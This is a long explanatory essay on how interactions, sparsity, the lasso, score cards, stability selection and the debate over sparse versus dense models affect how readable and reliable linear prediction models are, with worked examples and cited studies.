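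Even among bar graphs, layout can affect whether people notice an interaction. Boger and Franconeri, in *Reading a Graph Is Like Reading a Paragraph*, gave people 15 seconds to look at simple graphs and find interesting patterns. One graph used four bars to show the battery life of two phones on audio and video calls. Only one phone's battery lasted longer on video calls than on audio calls. When that phone's two bars were apart, 58% of participants missed this, compared with 32% when the bars were side by side. Participants weren't told what to look for, so this measures what people notice more than what they can understand. In a model with hundreds of possible interactions, noticing one may be harder than understanding it.

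Halford's experiment also varied how many variables interact at once, while linear models mostly contain many two-way interactions. Two-way interactions are easier to consider one at a time. If the effect of age depends on distance and also on floor area, a reader can adjust it for distance and then for floor area. A three-way interaction makes the adjustment for distance depend on floor area, so the reader has to consider all three variables together. The experiment gives a good reason to avoid interactions among four or five variables, but it doesn't show how many two-way interactions people can manage.

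### Why grouping stops working

When a linear model has no interactions, an estate agent who groups floor area, rooms and bathrooms into one item needs only the subtotal of their contributions, because the other terms don't depend on the three individual values.

Halford and colleagues explain that grouping variables makes the relations inside the group inaccessible. A speedometer reading of 60 kilometres an hour, for example, combines distance and time in one number. To work out how the speed would change if the distance were longer and the time shorter, the driver has to separate them again.

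An interaction between variables in different groups forces the agent to look behind a group's subtotal at the separate variables. Suppose the agent has summed up a flat's location as "40 euros above average". The agent can't work out the effect of the building's age from that figure, because the effect depends on the distance itself. With many such interactions, the agent has to keep going back to the individual variables. An interaction inside a group does less harm, because the agent can still sum up the group in one subtotal.

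When a problem is too complex, people may simplify it without noticing what they lose. Halford warns in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) that overloaded workers may simplify a task by leaving part of it out. With a linear model, the obvious shortcut is to ignore the products and read only the coefficients of the individual variables. A reader who does this with the first version of the new rent formula would conclude that each year of age adds 4 euros. With the centred version, they would conclude that each year subtracts 2 euros, which is at least right for a flat at the average distance.

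Even people with extensive experience in machine learning can find interactions hard to understand. In a small study of *FINCH* (2025), a tool that displays interactions in complex models, all the participants had such experience, and they found the display of interaction effects the hardest part to understand.

### The cost of leaving interactions out

An analyst could avoid these problems by leaving out interactions, but if an interaction is real, the simpler model is wrong. Suppose rents follow the new formula, and the three variables are independent and normally distributed. The best model without a product term is then the original rent formula, which subtracts 2 euros per year of age wherever the flat is. It underestimates the rent of an 80-year-old flat 1 kilometre from the station by 150 euros. For the roughly 9% of flats within 1.33 kilometres of the station, it predicts that rent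 falls with age when it actually rises.

The mistake would barely affect overall accuracy, because the simpler model still captures about 98% of the variation the full formula produces. That may be good enough for a landlord with flats all over the city, but not for one who owns old buildings near the station.

The treatment coefficient in a model without interactions may not be the average effect. Suppose a treatment does nothing for healthy people and adds 10 points to the health score of frail people, and the two groups are equally large. The average effect is 5 points. If half of the healthy people and a tenth of the frail people receive the treatment, a linear model with terms for treatment and frailty but no interaction estimates the effect at 2.6 points. Least squares gives more weight to the healthy group because it is split more evenly between treated and untreated people.

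An interaction term gives the correct effects, 0 and 10. *Regression and Causality* (2020) notes that this changes the question from the average effect to the effect in a particular group. In this example, the analyst can recover the average by weighting the two effects by group size, but a reader won't find it among the coefficients.

When an analyst adds only the interaction of interest to a model, that interaction's coefficient can be wrong, according to *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects*. This can happen if the model omits other interactions that affect the outcome and are correlated with the included one.

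Some interactions depend on how the analyst measures the outcome. If a drug halves everyone's risk, it lowers a frail person's from 20% to 10% and a healthy person's from 2% to 1%. A model of the risk in percentage points needs an interaction to describe this, but a model of the logarithm of the risk doesn't. The second model has fewer terms, but its readers have to understand logarithms. The wrong scale can also create false discoveries. When Domingue et al. (2022) used linear models for yes-or-no outcomes or counts, the models often indicated interactions that didn't exist.

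Testing many products also produces false discoveries. If none of the 4,950 pairs among 100 variables interacts, testing each at the usual 5% level will produce about 250 apparent interactions. Many analysts therefore consider a product only if both of its variables are already in the model, a restriction that Lengerich and colleagues describe as popular. This reduces the number of tests but can miss a strong interaction. Suppose the outcome depends on whether exactly one of two conditions is present, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither condition predicts the outcome by itself, so the analyst may leave them out of the model and never test their product.

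## How does sparsity make a linear model readable, and at what cost?

Using fewer variables reduces all these difficulties. A model with 1,000 variables has 499,500 pairs that could be correlated or interact, but a model with ten has only 45.

### The best-subset problem

The most direct way to get a sparse model is to find the one with the lowest average squared error among all models with at most k nonzero coefficients. Statisticians call this the best-subset problem. Choosing the variables is hard, but once we know which ones to use, least squares quickly finds their coefficients.

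There are about 1.9 trillion ways to choose ten of the 81 variables in the superconductor data. A computer that fitted a million models per second would need about three weeks to try them all. For ten out of 1,000 variables, it would need more than eight billion years.

If the variables are uncorrelated, the best k are the ones that correlate most strongly with the outcome, so no search is needed. With correlated variables, the value of each one depends on which others are in the model. In the earlier example of a suppressor, x₁ explains 10% of the variation in the signal and x₂ explains none, but together they recover it exactly. If a third variable explains 20%, it is the best single variable, but the best pair is x₁ and x₂. A method that adds the most useful variable at each step starts with the third one, so it can't select that pair.

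The problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, but many practical cases are easier. In 2016, Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues showed that modern solvers could often find the best subset within minutes for hundreds of variables and thousands of observations. Such a solver divides the possible subsets into branches, such as those that include floor area and those that don't. For each branch, it calculates a limit on how good any model in it could be. If it has already found a model better than that limit, it discards the whole branch.

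### Why the lasso produces exact zeros

The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, replaces the search with a penalty. It minimises

average squared error + α × sum of absolute coefficients

A computer can do this quickly even with thousands of variables. To see why some coefficients are exactly zero, suppose the variables are standardised and uncorrelated, so we can work out each coefficient separately. If least squares gives a variable the coefficient c, using b instead raises the average squared error by (b − c)².

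Let α be 0.4 and c be 0.1. As b rises from zero, the error at first falls at a rate of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, while the penalty rises at a rate of 0.4. Any nonzero coefficient therefore adds more penalty than it removes error, so the best value of b is exactly zero. If c is 0.9, the error at first falls at a rate of 1.8, so increasing b reduces the sum of the error and the penalty until the two rates are equal, at b = 0.7.

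The general rule, called soft-thresholding, moves every coefficient towards zero by α/2, here 0.2, and sets any coefficient closer to zero than that to exactly zero. Ridge regression doesn't set coefficients to zero because its penalty, α × b², is almost flat near zero. A small step away from zero adds almost no penalty, so even a weak variable gets a nonzero coefficient.

The table compares the methods for four variables, assuming that the outcome is standardised too.

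| | Least squares | Best subset of two | Lasso (α = 0.4) | Ridge (α = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coefficient | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| Second coefficient | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Third coefficient | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Fourth coefficient | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Variation explained | 91% | 90% | 82% | 84% |

The lasso selects the same two variables as the best subset, but it explains much less of the variation. Dropping the two weak variables lowers the explained variation by only about one percentage point, and shrinking the coefficients of the other two lowers it by another eight. Shrinkage also distorts the comparison between the two remaining variables. The first coefficient is three times the second under least squares but seven times under the lasso.

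Analysts can undo the shrinkage by using the lasso only to choose variables and then fitting those by least squares. But with few or noisy cases, least squares partly fits chance patterns, and some shrinkage makes predictions for new cases more accurate.

When two variables are nearly identical, the lasso may keep only one of them. The elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty, tends to keep both and give them similar coefficients, so the model has more variables but is more stable. The group lasso keeps or drops whole groups of variables. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) recommends it for genetic data, where the groups can be biological pathways. The model may still use many genes, but a doctor can describe it as relying mainly on, say, two pathways.

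### Score cards

Even five coefficients are awkward to use by hand if they have several decimal places. A risk score, or score card, is a sparse linear model with small whole-number coefficients and usually yes-or-no variables, so people can add up the points without multiplying. Some are short enough to memorise, such as CHADS₂, which doctors use to estimate the risk of stroke. The letters of its name stand for its five variables.

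*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives a card, built from data on 961 biopsy patients, for estimating the risk that a breast lesion is malignant.

| Observation | Points |
|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 |

| Total | −7 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
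|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 6.0% | 10.6% | 13.8% | 17.9% | 22.8% | 28.6% | 35.2% | 42.4% | 50.0% | 57.6% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

Anyone can check a prediction in a few seconds. For example, a 65-year-old patient whose lesion is oval with a sharply defined margin has a total of −2 − 5 + 3 = −4, which means a risk of 13.8%. If the margin were spiky instead, the total would be 3 and the risk 57.6%.

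On patients held back for testing, the card had an AUC of 0.853. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a malignant lesion than to one with a benign lesion, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The card loses some detail for high totals because it gives the same risk, 71.4%, for every total from 5 upwards. The formula behind it puts the risk for the highest possible total, 9, at about 89%.

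The traditional way to make a card is to fit a sparse model and round its coefficients. Liu and colleagues show how rounding can go wrong, using lasso coefficients of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. The lasso has already shrunk these, and rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Half of the variables disappear, and the first now counts no more than the second or third. Multiplying the coefficients by about 3.45 before rounding gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which roughly preserves their proportions. The card's formula then divides the total by 3.45 when converting it into a risk.

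RiskSLIM, the method in Ustun and Rudin's *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), searches directly among scorecards with whole-number points, typically from −5 to 5, instead of rounding a finished model. It penalises each variable used. Given enough time, it can prove that no better card exists within the chosen limits on points and variables. If the best card still predicts poorly, the developer knows that the limits are too strict and that more searching won't help.

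FasterRisk is faster but doesn't provide this proof. It adds variables one at a time but keeps the ten best partial models at each step, so it is less likely to miss a pair like x₁ and x₂. Then it scales the coefficients by about 20 different multipliers and rounds them one by one. On five of six test datasets, RiskSLIM hit a 15-minute time limit when building larger cards. FasterRisk finished within minutes, and its cards had higher AUCs.

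### Equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 for an even simpler kind of model, in which every standardised variable has a coefficient of 1 or −1. He found that such models often predict about as well as fitted ones, provided the signs are right. The sociologist Ernest Burgess had already used this idea in 1928 to predict whether American prisoners would succeed on parole, scoring them from 0 to 21 with one point for each favourable factor. His model has more variables than most score cards, but using it only requires counting.

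Equal weights work because changing the weights often has little effect on a weighted sum. Suppose the best coefficients for four standardised variables are 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the variables are uncorrelated, their unweighted sum has a correlation of 0.91 with the weighted sum. If every pair of variables has a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the two sums rises to 0.98.

With many variables, equal weights and sparsity suit opposite kinds of model. We can simplify the earlier dense models with 1,000 independent variables either by keeping only the ten largest coefficients or by keeping all 1,000 signs and making the coefficients equal in size. The table shows how strongly each simplified model's predictions correlate with the original's.

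| Sizes of the 1,000 coefficients | Ten largest only | All 1,000, equal in size |
|---|---|---|
| Inversely proportional to rank | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Normally distributed around zero | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| All equal | 0.10 | 1.00 |

A tally, which gives every variable equal weight, does quite well if the coefficients are similar in size, but if a few variables dominate, the hundreds of unimportant ones outweigh them in the total.

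A tally of 1,000 variables isn't easy to understand, though. Somebody still has to look up 1,000 values, and the only explanation for a high score is that more factors counted for it than against it. The signs are also harder to get right when variables are correlated, as with the number of rooms in the model of rents. When Ustun and Rudin converted a large pool of fitted models into cards and kept the best one, equal weights did worse than ordinary rounding.

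### What a short model costs in accuracy

A sparse linear model can lose accuracy because it leaves variables out or because it is linear. Comparisons with complex models often combine these two losses.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the lasso used fewer coefficients than ordinary linear regression across 137 regression datasets, with no significant difference in accuracy. Leaving variables out therefore typically had little effect on accuracy, although an average over many datasets can hide a large loss on a few. Both methods did clearly worse than explainable boosting machines, which add up a curve for each variable and can include some interactions. Across 79 classification datasets, these machines did slightly better than the other methods, whose results mostly overlapped.

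Depending on the dataset, a linear model can predict almost as well as a more complex model or far worse. *XNNTab* (2025) compares logistic regression with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on seven classification datasets. It uses the macro F1 score, which weights every class equally and equals 1 for perfect predictions. Logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716 on one dataset, but on another they scored 0.358 and 0.974. A single decision tree reached 0.932 on that second dataset, so logistic regression's low score there was due to its linear form rather than a general lack of complexity.

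Additive models, which add up curves, often perform nearly as well as the best complex models. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, and the complex models scored at most about 0.844. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a larger gap, with an AUC of 0.900 for an additive model and 0.917 for a complex one. Neither additive model was a sparse linear model, so these results can't show how much predictive performance a short score card would lose.

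In *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) measured that loss more directly. They predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital, using an extension of FasterRisk that also limits the number of variables. They trained their cards on about 30,000 patients from the MIMIC III database, then tested them on patients from other hospitals in the eICU database. The table gives the AUC of their cards and of three scores that hospitals already use.

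| Model | Variables | MIMIC III | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| New card | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| New card | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | not available | 0.873 |

In the second database, the new ten-variable card correctly ranked about 84 of every 100 pairs of patients in which one died and the other survived. APACHE IVa, with 142 variables, ranked about 87 correctly. Beyond 30 variables, adding more improved the cards only slightly. OASIS, which also uses ten variables, ranked about 3.9 fewer pairs per 100 correctly than the new card, which ranked about 2.9 fewer than APACHE IVa. The choice of variables and points therefore affected accuracy more than the limit of ten variables did.

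A sparse model can have many more numbers to read than variables. The 15-variable card contains about 50 numbers, because it divides most variables into several ranges with different points. The ranges also make the card less linear in the original measurements. For example, it adds points for both a low and a high body temperature, which a single coefficient couldn't do.

A long model has practical drawbacks too. Zhu and colleagues couldn't calculate APACHE IVa for the first database because it lacked the patients' diagnoses on admission. In the second, APACHE IVa predicted about 25% more deaths among women than occurred, while the ten-variable card's prediction was within 1% of the actual number. This difference may be because APACHE IVa is older and death rates have changed, so it isn't necessarily a benefit of sparsity.

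The trade-off also appears when a model predicts a quantity instead of a yes-or-no outcome. *RegScore* (2025), which extends score cards to quantities, reports that longer cards predict better than shorter ones, and that cards predict worse than the best complex model. The sparse final layers that Wong and colleagues fitted to neural networks also lost one to six percentage points of accuracy in the three tasks described earlier.

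### The cost depends on the variables

A model may need hundreds of variables only because they are the wrong ones. In *SeqMaestro*, Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a chemical mark that helps to silence genes would return early or late to 200-letter stretches of mouse DNA after a drug had removed it. One set of 800 yes-or-no variables recorded which letter (A, C, G or T) stood at each position. Models limited to ten of these variables reached an AUC of only 0.64.

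A model with a single variable, the density of places where a C is followed by a G, reached 0.84. The best models with ten variables of this more elaborate kind reached 0.87. All of these variables come from the same 200 letters, so the sparse models improved without any new information.

The researchers attribute the poor result to the signal being spread across the whole stretch. The signal also depends on combinations of neighbouring letters. Counting the places where a G follows a C is the same as adding up 199 interactions, one for each pair of neighbouring positions, all with the same coefficient. Writing out every interaction would make the model dense, but the count is a single variable that a biologist already understands.

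This is a form of chunking, and it works only because the 199 terms have equal coefficients and a shared meaning. If each position needed a different coefficient, a count would lose part of the signal. The researchers used a language model to propose many of their variables, and a biologist may find some of those much harder to grasp than the count.

### Is there usually a simple model that predicts as well?

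In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who worked on both RiskSLIM and FasterRisk, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that when a dataset consists of meaningful variables and has been carefully prepared, logistic regression and other simple models often do about as well as complex ones.

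Rudin's main example is a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data brought larger improvements. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse ones with carefully constructed variables.

Rudin also points to COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, but three rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate on data from a Florida county. This is weaker evidence. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that simple models can match the best complex ones.

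The DNA example supports Rudin's emphasis on constructing good variables. But requiring good variables also makes the claim hard to refute, because one can blame any remaining gap on variables that nobody has constructed yet. An analyst who has only the variables in the *XNNTab* dataset with the largest gap would get much worse predictions by insisting on a linear model.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives a mathematical reason to expect simple models to do well. It defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose error on the training data is within a small margin of the lowest. In Liu and colleagues' breast-lesion data, for example, a second card replaces the points for an oval shape with one point for being 45 or older and leaves the other four lines unchanged. Its AUC on test patients is 0.859, compared with 0.853 for the first card.

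If very many models fit about equally well, a simple one is likely to be among them. Suppose that simple models are scattered at random among the complex ones, and that a share R of all models belongs to the Rashomon set. With N simple models, the chance that every one of them falls outside the set is about

(1 − R)ᴺ

If R is 1% and there are 500 simple models, this chance is less than 1%. If R is 0.1%, it is 61%.

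Semenova and colleagues also prove a version with more realistic conditions, since real simple models aren't scattered at random. They assume that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, and that a small change to a model changes its error only slightly. If the set is also large enough, it contains several simple models.

The argument fails if simple models are bunched together far from the good ones, or if the error jumps when a model changes slightly. The first problem is more likely with sparse linear models. For example, if an outcome depends equally on 1,000 independent variables, no sparse model comes close to the full one.

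A variable that closely follows another is often easier to drop, because the other can replace it. But the loss also depends on how strongly each variable is correlated with the outcome, here rent. Floor area and the number of rooms are equally correlated with each other in both sets of flats. In the second set, where the number of rooms had a correlation of 0.58 with rent, dropping it lowers the share of variation explained from 36.1% to 36.0%. In the first set, where that correlation was 0.50, dropping it lowers the share from 41% to 36%.

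The size of the Rashomon set doesn't always show whether an accurate sparse model exists. Semenova and colleagues prove that in ridge regression the size depends only on the variables, not the outcome. If we use the same 1,000 independent variables to predict one outcome that depends on a single variable and another that depends equally on all of them, the two Rashomon sets are the same size, but only the first contains an accurate sparse model. A large set is therefore not enough to guarantee such a model unless simple models also lie close to the good ones.

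The researchers tested their ideas on 38 classification datasets. They estimated the size of each Rashomon set by sampling decision trees, and compared five algorithms, from logistic regression to large collections of trees. Wherever the set was relatively large, all five algorithms had accuracy within about 5% of each other. Where it was small, a case in which the theory guarantees nothing, their accuracy was sometimes similar and sometimes very different.

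"Relatively large" here means about 10⁻³⁷ percent of all the trees considered. At that size, the argument from random scattering works only if there are more than 10³⁹ simple models, so the experiments don't confirm it directly. They do support the practical test of running several standard algorithms before searching for the best sparse model. Running them is much easier than the search, and if they all predict about equally well, the search is probably worthwhile. But most of the 38 datasets had only 15 to 25 variables, so they provide little evidence about how often the test works when there are hundreds.

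## When does a sparse model mislead?

Suppose a lasso predicts rents well with ten of 1,000 variables. The model uses only those ten, because a variable with a coefficient of zero can't affect any prediction. But even if the model is very accurate, a reader would often be wrong to conclude that nothing else matters for rents, or that anyone who repeated the study would find the same ten.

In the second set of flats, for example, removing the number of rooms from the model barely reduces its accuracy, but this is only because floor area carries nearly the same information, not because tenants don't care about rooms.

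### Ten lists from one dataset

Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, show how much such lists can vary. They used 150 variables from the 2011 American Housing Survey to predict the value of 51,808 owner-occupied homes, training on 10,000 homes and testing on the rest. The lasso predicted better than least squares, explaining 43.3% of the variation in the logarithm of value, compared with 41.7%.

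They then divided all the homes at random into ten parts of about 5,000 and fitted a lasso to each. Every lasso gave more than half of the variables a coefficient of zero, but many variables used in one part were dropped in another. There were few stable patterns across the parts, although accuracy stayed roughly the same. They used the same penalty each time, so the differences came only from which homes were in each part.

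One lasso left out the number of dining rooms, but this doesn't show that dining rooms have no effect on the value of a house. Least squares would report a large standard error for a variable with close substitutes. The lasso normally reports a zero with no standard error, which looks more certain even if the data are equally uninformative.

### How the lasso chooses between substitutes

Sharma and colleagues found that least-squares coefficients vary widely from sample to sample when variables are strongly correlated. With the lasso, the same uncertainty also changes which variables are selected.

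If we start with a very high penalty and lower it gradually, the first variable to get a nonzero coefficient is the one that correlates most strongly with the outcome. In the second set of flats, that variable is floor area, with a correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.58 for rooms. But if we draw random samples of 100 flats from a population with these correlations, rooms will have the stronger correlation in about one sample in five. Whichever variable enters first explains most of what the other could have explained, so the other's coefficient stays at zero until the penalty is much lower.

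More data help in this case because floor area is the slightly better predictor. With 1,000 flats, rooms would come first in fewer than one sample in 100. But more data wouldn't help if the substitutes were equally good. Suppose a dataset contains five groups of four interchangeable variables, and the lasso picks one from each group at random. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible lists, all equally accurate, and two samples will agree on average on about one of the five variables.

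The lasso can also select a variable that has no effect on the outcome. Suppose an outcome is exactly x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and standardised, and a third standardised variable, x₃, correlates at 0.6 with both. So x₃ has a correlation of 0.85 with the outcome, while x₁ and x₂ each have a correlation of 0.71. With a penalty of α = 0.2, the lasso gives coefficients of 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07. Lowering the penalty shrinks the third coefficient, but it reaches zero only when the penalty is zero, even with unlimited data.

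Given enough data and a suitable penalty, the lasso finds the right variables if what statisticians call the irrepresentable condition holds. When the relevant variables are independent of each other and have positive coefficients, as here, the condition requires an irrelevant variable's correlations with them to add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 1.2. An analyst can't check the condition on real data without already knowing which variables are relevant.

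### Stability selection

An analyst can at least find out how much a list of selected variables depends on the sample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed drawing a random half of the cases, running the lasso on it, and noting which variables it selects. After about 100 repetitions, the analyst sets a threshold between 60% and 90% and keeps the variables that the lasso selected in at least that share of the halves.

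One test of stability selection used 115 samples of a bacterium that makes vitamin B2, with the activity of 4,088 genes as variables for predicting how fast it makes the vitamin. The researchers shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that the other 4,082 could carry no information about the rate. When they chose the lasso's penalty in the usual way, by how well the model predicts held-out data, the lasso included 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes chosen were all among the six unshuffled ones.

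All six ranked ahead of every shuffled gene when the researchers also varied the penalty at random for each variable. The example with x₃ shows why this works. If we toss a coin for each of the three variables and double its penalty on heads, there are eight equally likely outcomes. The lasso selects x₁ and x₂ in all eight but x₃ in only five, so a threshold of 70% removes x₃.

Stability selection also comes with a guarantee. If there are p variables, the lasso selects q of them on average from each half of the data, and the threshold is t, then

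expected number of false selections ≤ q² / ((2t − 1) × p)

With 1,000 variables, a threshold of 0.9 and an average of 28 selections, the limit is 784 / 800, or about one false variable in the final list. The proof makes the mild assumption that the lasso does no worse than random guessing. It also assumes that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that in practice this means each is equally likely to be selected. This second assumption is much less realistic, since an irrelevant variable that resembles a relevant one is more likely to be selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that the assumption is stronger than one would wish, but report that the limit held up well on real data.

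In *Variable selection with error control* (2011), Rajen Shah and Richard Samworth proved limits that need neither assumption. Their version uses both halves of each split of the data. But their limits apply to variables that the lasso seldom selects, which aren't necessarily the ones without a real effect.

### Splitting the vote

A list that passes this test is more repeatable, but it can leave out the most important influence on the outcome. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) consider a strong influence that researchers can't measure directly. They have only several equally good proxies for it, such as different test scores for the same ability. The paper proves for a simple case with two proxies that the lasso tends to select one of them, each with equal probability, before it selects a weaker variable. With ten proxies, the lasso will select each one in only about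 a tenth of the halves, so none reaches the threshold even though nearly every half leads to one of them being selected.

In their simulation, ten proxies each had a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden quantity. Another ten variables had separate, weaker effects, and 80 had none. Any single proxy would have predicted better than any of the other 90 variables, but stability selection ranked many of the weak variables above the proxies. As a result, it predicted worse than the plain lasso at most model sizes.

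Faletto and Bien therefore count how often the lasso selects at least one member of a group, an option Meinshausen and Bühlmann had mentioned in passing. If it does so often, they replace the group with a weighted average of its members. In the rent model, the list would then include "size", rather than floor area in one sample and rooms in the next.

The averaged variable may use all ten proxies, so the model is less sparse than it looks, but a reader only has to understand one idea. The analyst has to know the groups in advance or estimate them from the correlations. This works well if the variables form tight clusters, and less well if each correlates moderately with many others.

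### The illusion of sparsity

A sparse model can leave out variables that matter. Suppose an outcome depends on 130 independent, standardised variables, each with a coefficient of 0.05, which together explain 32.5% of its variation. With 659 cases, least squares estimates each coefficient with a standard error of about 0.036, so most of them are hard to distinguish from zero. An analyst who keeps only the variables significant at the usual 5% level will keep about 37. A second sample of the same size will also give about 37, but only about 11 will be on both lists. Each list suggests that most of the variables don't matter, when they all matter equally. A list could be too short in this way even if every sample produced the same one.

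*Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2017) examines whether economic outcomes depend on a few variables or many. The lasso can't answer this question, because it sets some coefficients to zero even when none of the true coefficients are zero. In the researchers' artificial data, where all 100 variables had an effect, the lasso set far too many coefficients to zero.

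They used a Bayesian method instead. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible set of coefficients is before seeing the data, and then updates it using the data. Under their prior, each coefficient is nonzero with probability q. The nonzero ones come from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width determines how strongly the model shrinks them. Every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, so the result can be a model with a few large coefficients or one with many small ones. They applied this method to six well-known datasets, and *Econometrica* published the final version in 2021.

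| What the model predicts | Possible variables | Cases | Best-supported value of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 | about 0.23 |
| Economic growth of countries, 1960 to 1985 | 60 | 90 | about 1 |
| Return on US shares over Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | 1, but with little evidence |
| Returns on individual US shares | 144 | 1.4 million | between the extremes |
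| Changes in murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | close to 0 |
| Court rulings on government seizure of property | 138 | 312 | about 1 |

Only the murder data clearly favoured a sparse model, where one variable, squared income, stood out. For industrial production, the best models used about 30 of the 130 variables, but it wasn't possible to tell from the data which 30. No variable was consistently included or excluded, probably because many of the variables carry similar information.

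Models limited to five or ten variables generally predicted new data worse than the full method, except for murder rates. Picking one small model usually gave worse predictions than averaging many. But the average of many sparse linear models is also a linear model, and it uses every variable that any of them uses. So in these datasets, better accuracy usually meant giving up a short list of variables.

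Giannone and colleagues also point out that sparsity depends on how analysts define the variables. If one combination of all 130 indicators determined industrial production, the model would be dense in the indicators but would need only one variable if somebody computed the combination first. The count of C-G pairs in the DNA example is such a combination. So Giannone and colleagues' results concern economic variables as economists usually record them.

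### How much depends on the prior

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, replied that the method favours dense models. It assumes that nonzero coefficients follow a bell curve, which puts most of them close to zero. Including a variable with a tiny coefficient gives almost the same predictions as leaving it out, so the method can hardly distinguish the two cases and may include many variables that have no effect.

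To test this, they added two columns of random numbers to five of the six datasets. In the murder data, the method included these columns less than 4% of the time. It included them 12% to 21% of the time for industrial production and court rulings, about 55% for countries' economic growth, and 71% and 48% for the return on shares over Treasury bills. In that last dataset, one of the random columns ranked third among 18 variables.

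They also replaced the bell curve with a distribution that allows more large coefficients. In the model of court rulings, the number of variables with a better than even chance of being included fell from 106 to 30. For industrial production, only seven of the 130 variables had a better than even chance, which looks like a sparse model.

The test with random numbers is less damaging than it seems. The two datasets that did badly have only 90 and 68 cases, and the prior gives every variable an even chance of inclusion on average, so a variable's chance stays near 50% if the data contain almost no information about it. Chances near 50% are therefore a sign of weak data and don't show that economic growth depends on everything. The change of distribution is a stronger objection because it altered the result for industrial production, which had 659 cases. But none of Fava and Lopes's experiments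 checked whether the sparser models predict new data better.

*Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) found a similar dependence on the prior in models that forecast several economic series at once. The paper ranked several priors from sparse to dense before using any data, and the fitted models had much the same order. In artificial data, the type of prior that did best, sparse or dense, was the one that matched the true model.

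So the number of variables that matter in these datasets depends partly on what the analyst assumes. Fava and Lopes agree with Giannone and colleagues that nobody should simply assume an economic outcome depends on only a few variables.

### Polygenic scores

Economists seldom have enough cases to tell whether many variables have small effects or no effect, but geneticists now have data on millions of people. They use linear models called polygenic scores to predict traits such as height. Each variable corresponds to a place in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. Its value is the number of copies of a given letter that a person has there, which can be 0, 1 or 2.

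In 2010, Hana Lango Allen and colleagues linked 180 regions of the genome to height in a study of about 180,000 people. Together these regions explained about 10% of the variation. In 2022, Loïc Yengo and colleagues used data on 5.4 million people to link 12,111 variants to height, which explained about 40% of the variation among people of European ancestry. If all the variants contributed equally, an extra copy of a common one would change a person's height by about half a millimetre. The 180 regions that the smaller study could detect were only a small part of what affects height.

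The lasso works well on genetic data. Louis Lello and colleagues used it in 2018 to predict height from the DNA of almost half a million people, and it explained about 40% of the variation in height. It set most of the coefficients to zero but kept about 20,000 variants. A geneticist may call this model sparse because it leaves out most of the genome, but it still has too many variables for anyone to read.

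Many of the selected variants are also substitutes. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants are correlated, and a variant in the score may have no effect itself but lie close to one that does. These correlations differ between populations, so a good substitute in one population may be a poor one in another. This is one reason why the variants that Yengo and colleagues found explain only 10% to 20% of the variation in height among people of other ancestries.

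Other traits depend on only a few variables. Huntington's disease results from a change in a single gene, so a model that used thousands of variants to predict it would be needlessly complicated. The right number of variables depends on the trait, not on how readable we want the model to be.

### Do people want the shortest model?

In a 2014 position paper, *Comprehensible Classification Models*, Alex Freitas questioned whether people always prefer a short list of variables. He argued that a model's size is a poor measure of its comprehensibility because it ignores what the model contains. An expert may also distrust a model that looks too simple for the problem.

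Johannes Fürnkranz, Tomáš Kliegr and Heiko Paulheim tested whether people find shorter if-then rules more plausible. They recruited people online, showed them pairs of rules of different lengths, and collected about 3,000 judgements of which rule was more plausible. People had no strong preference for the shorter rule, and on some topics they slightly preferred the longer one.

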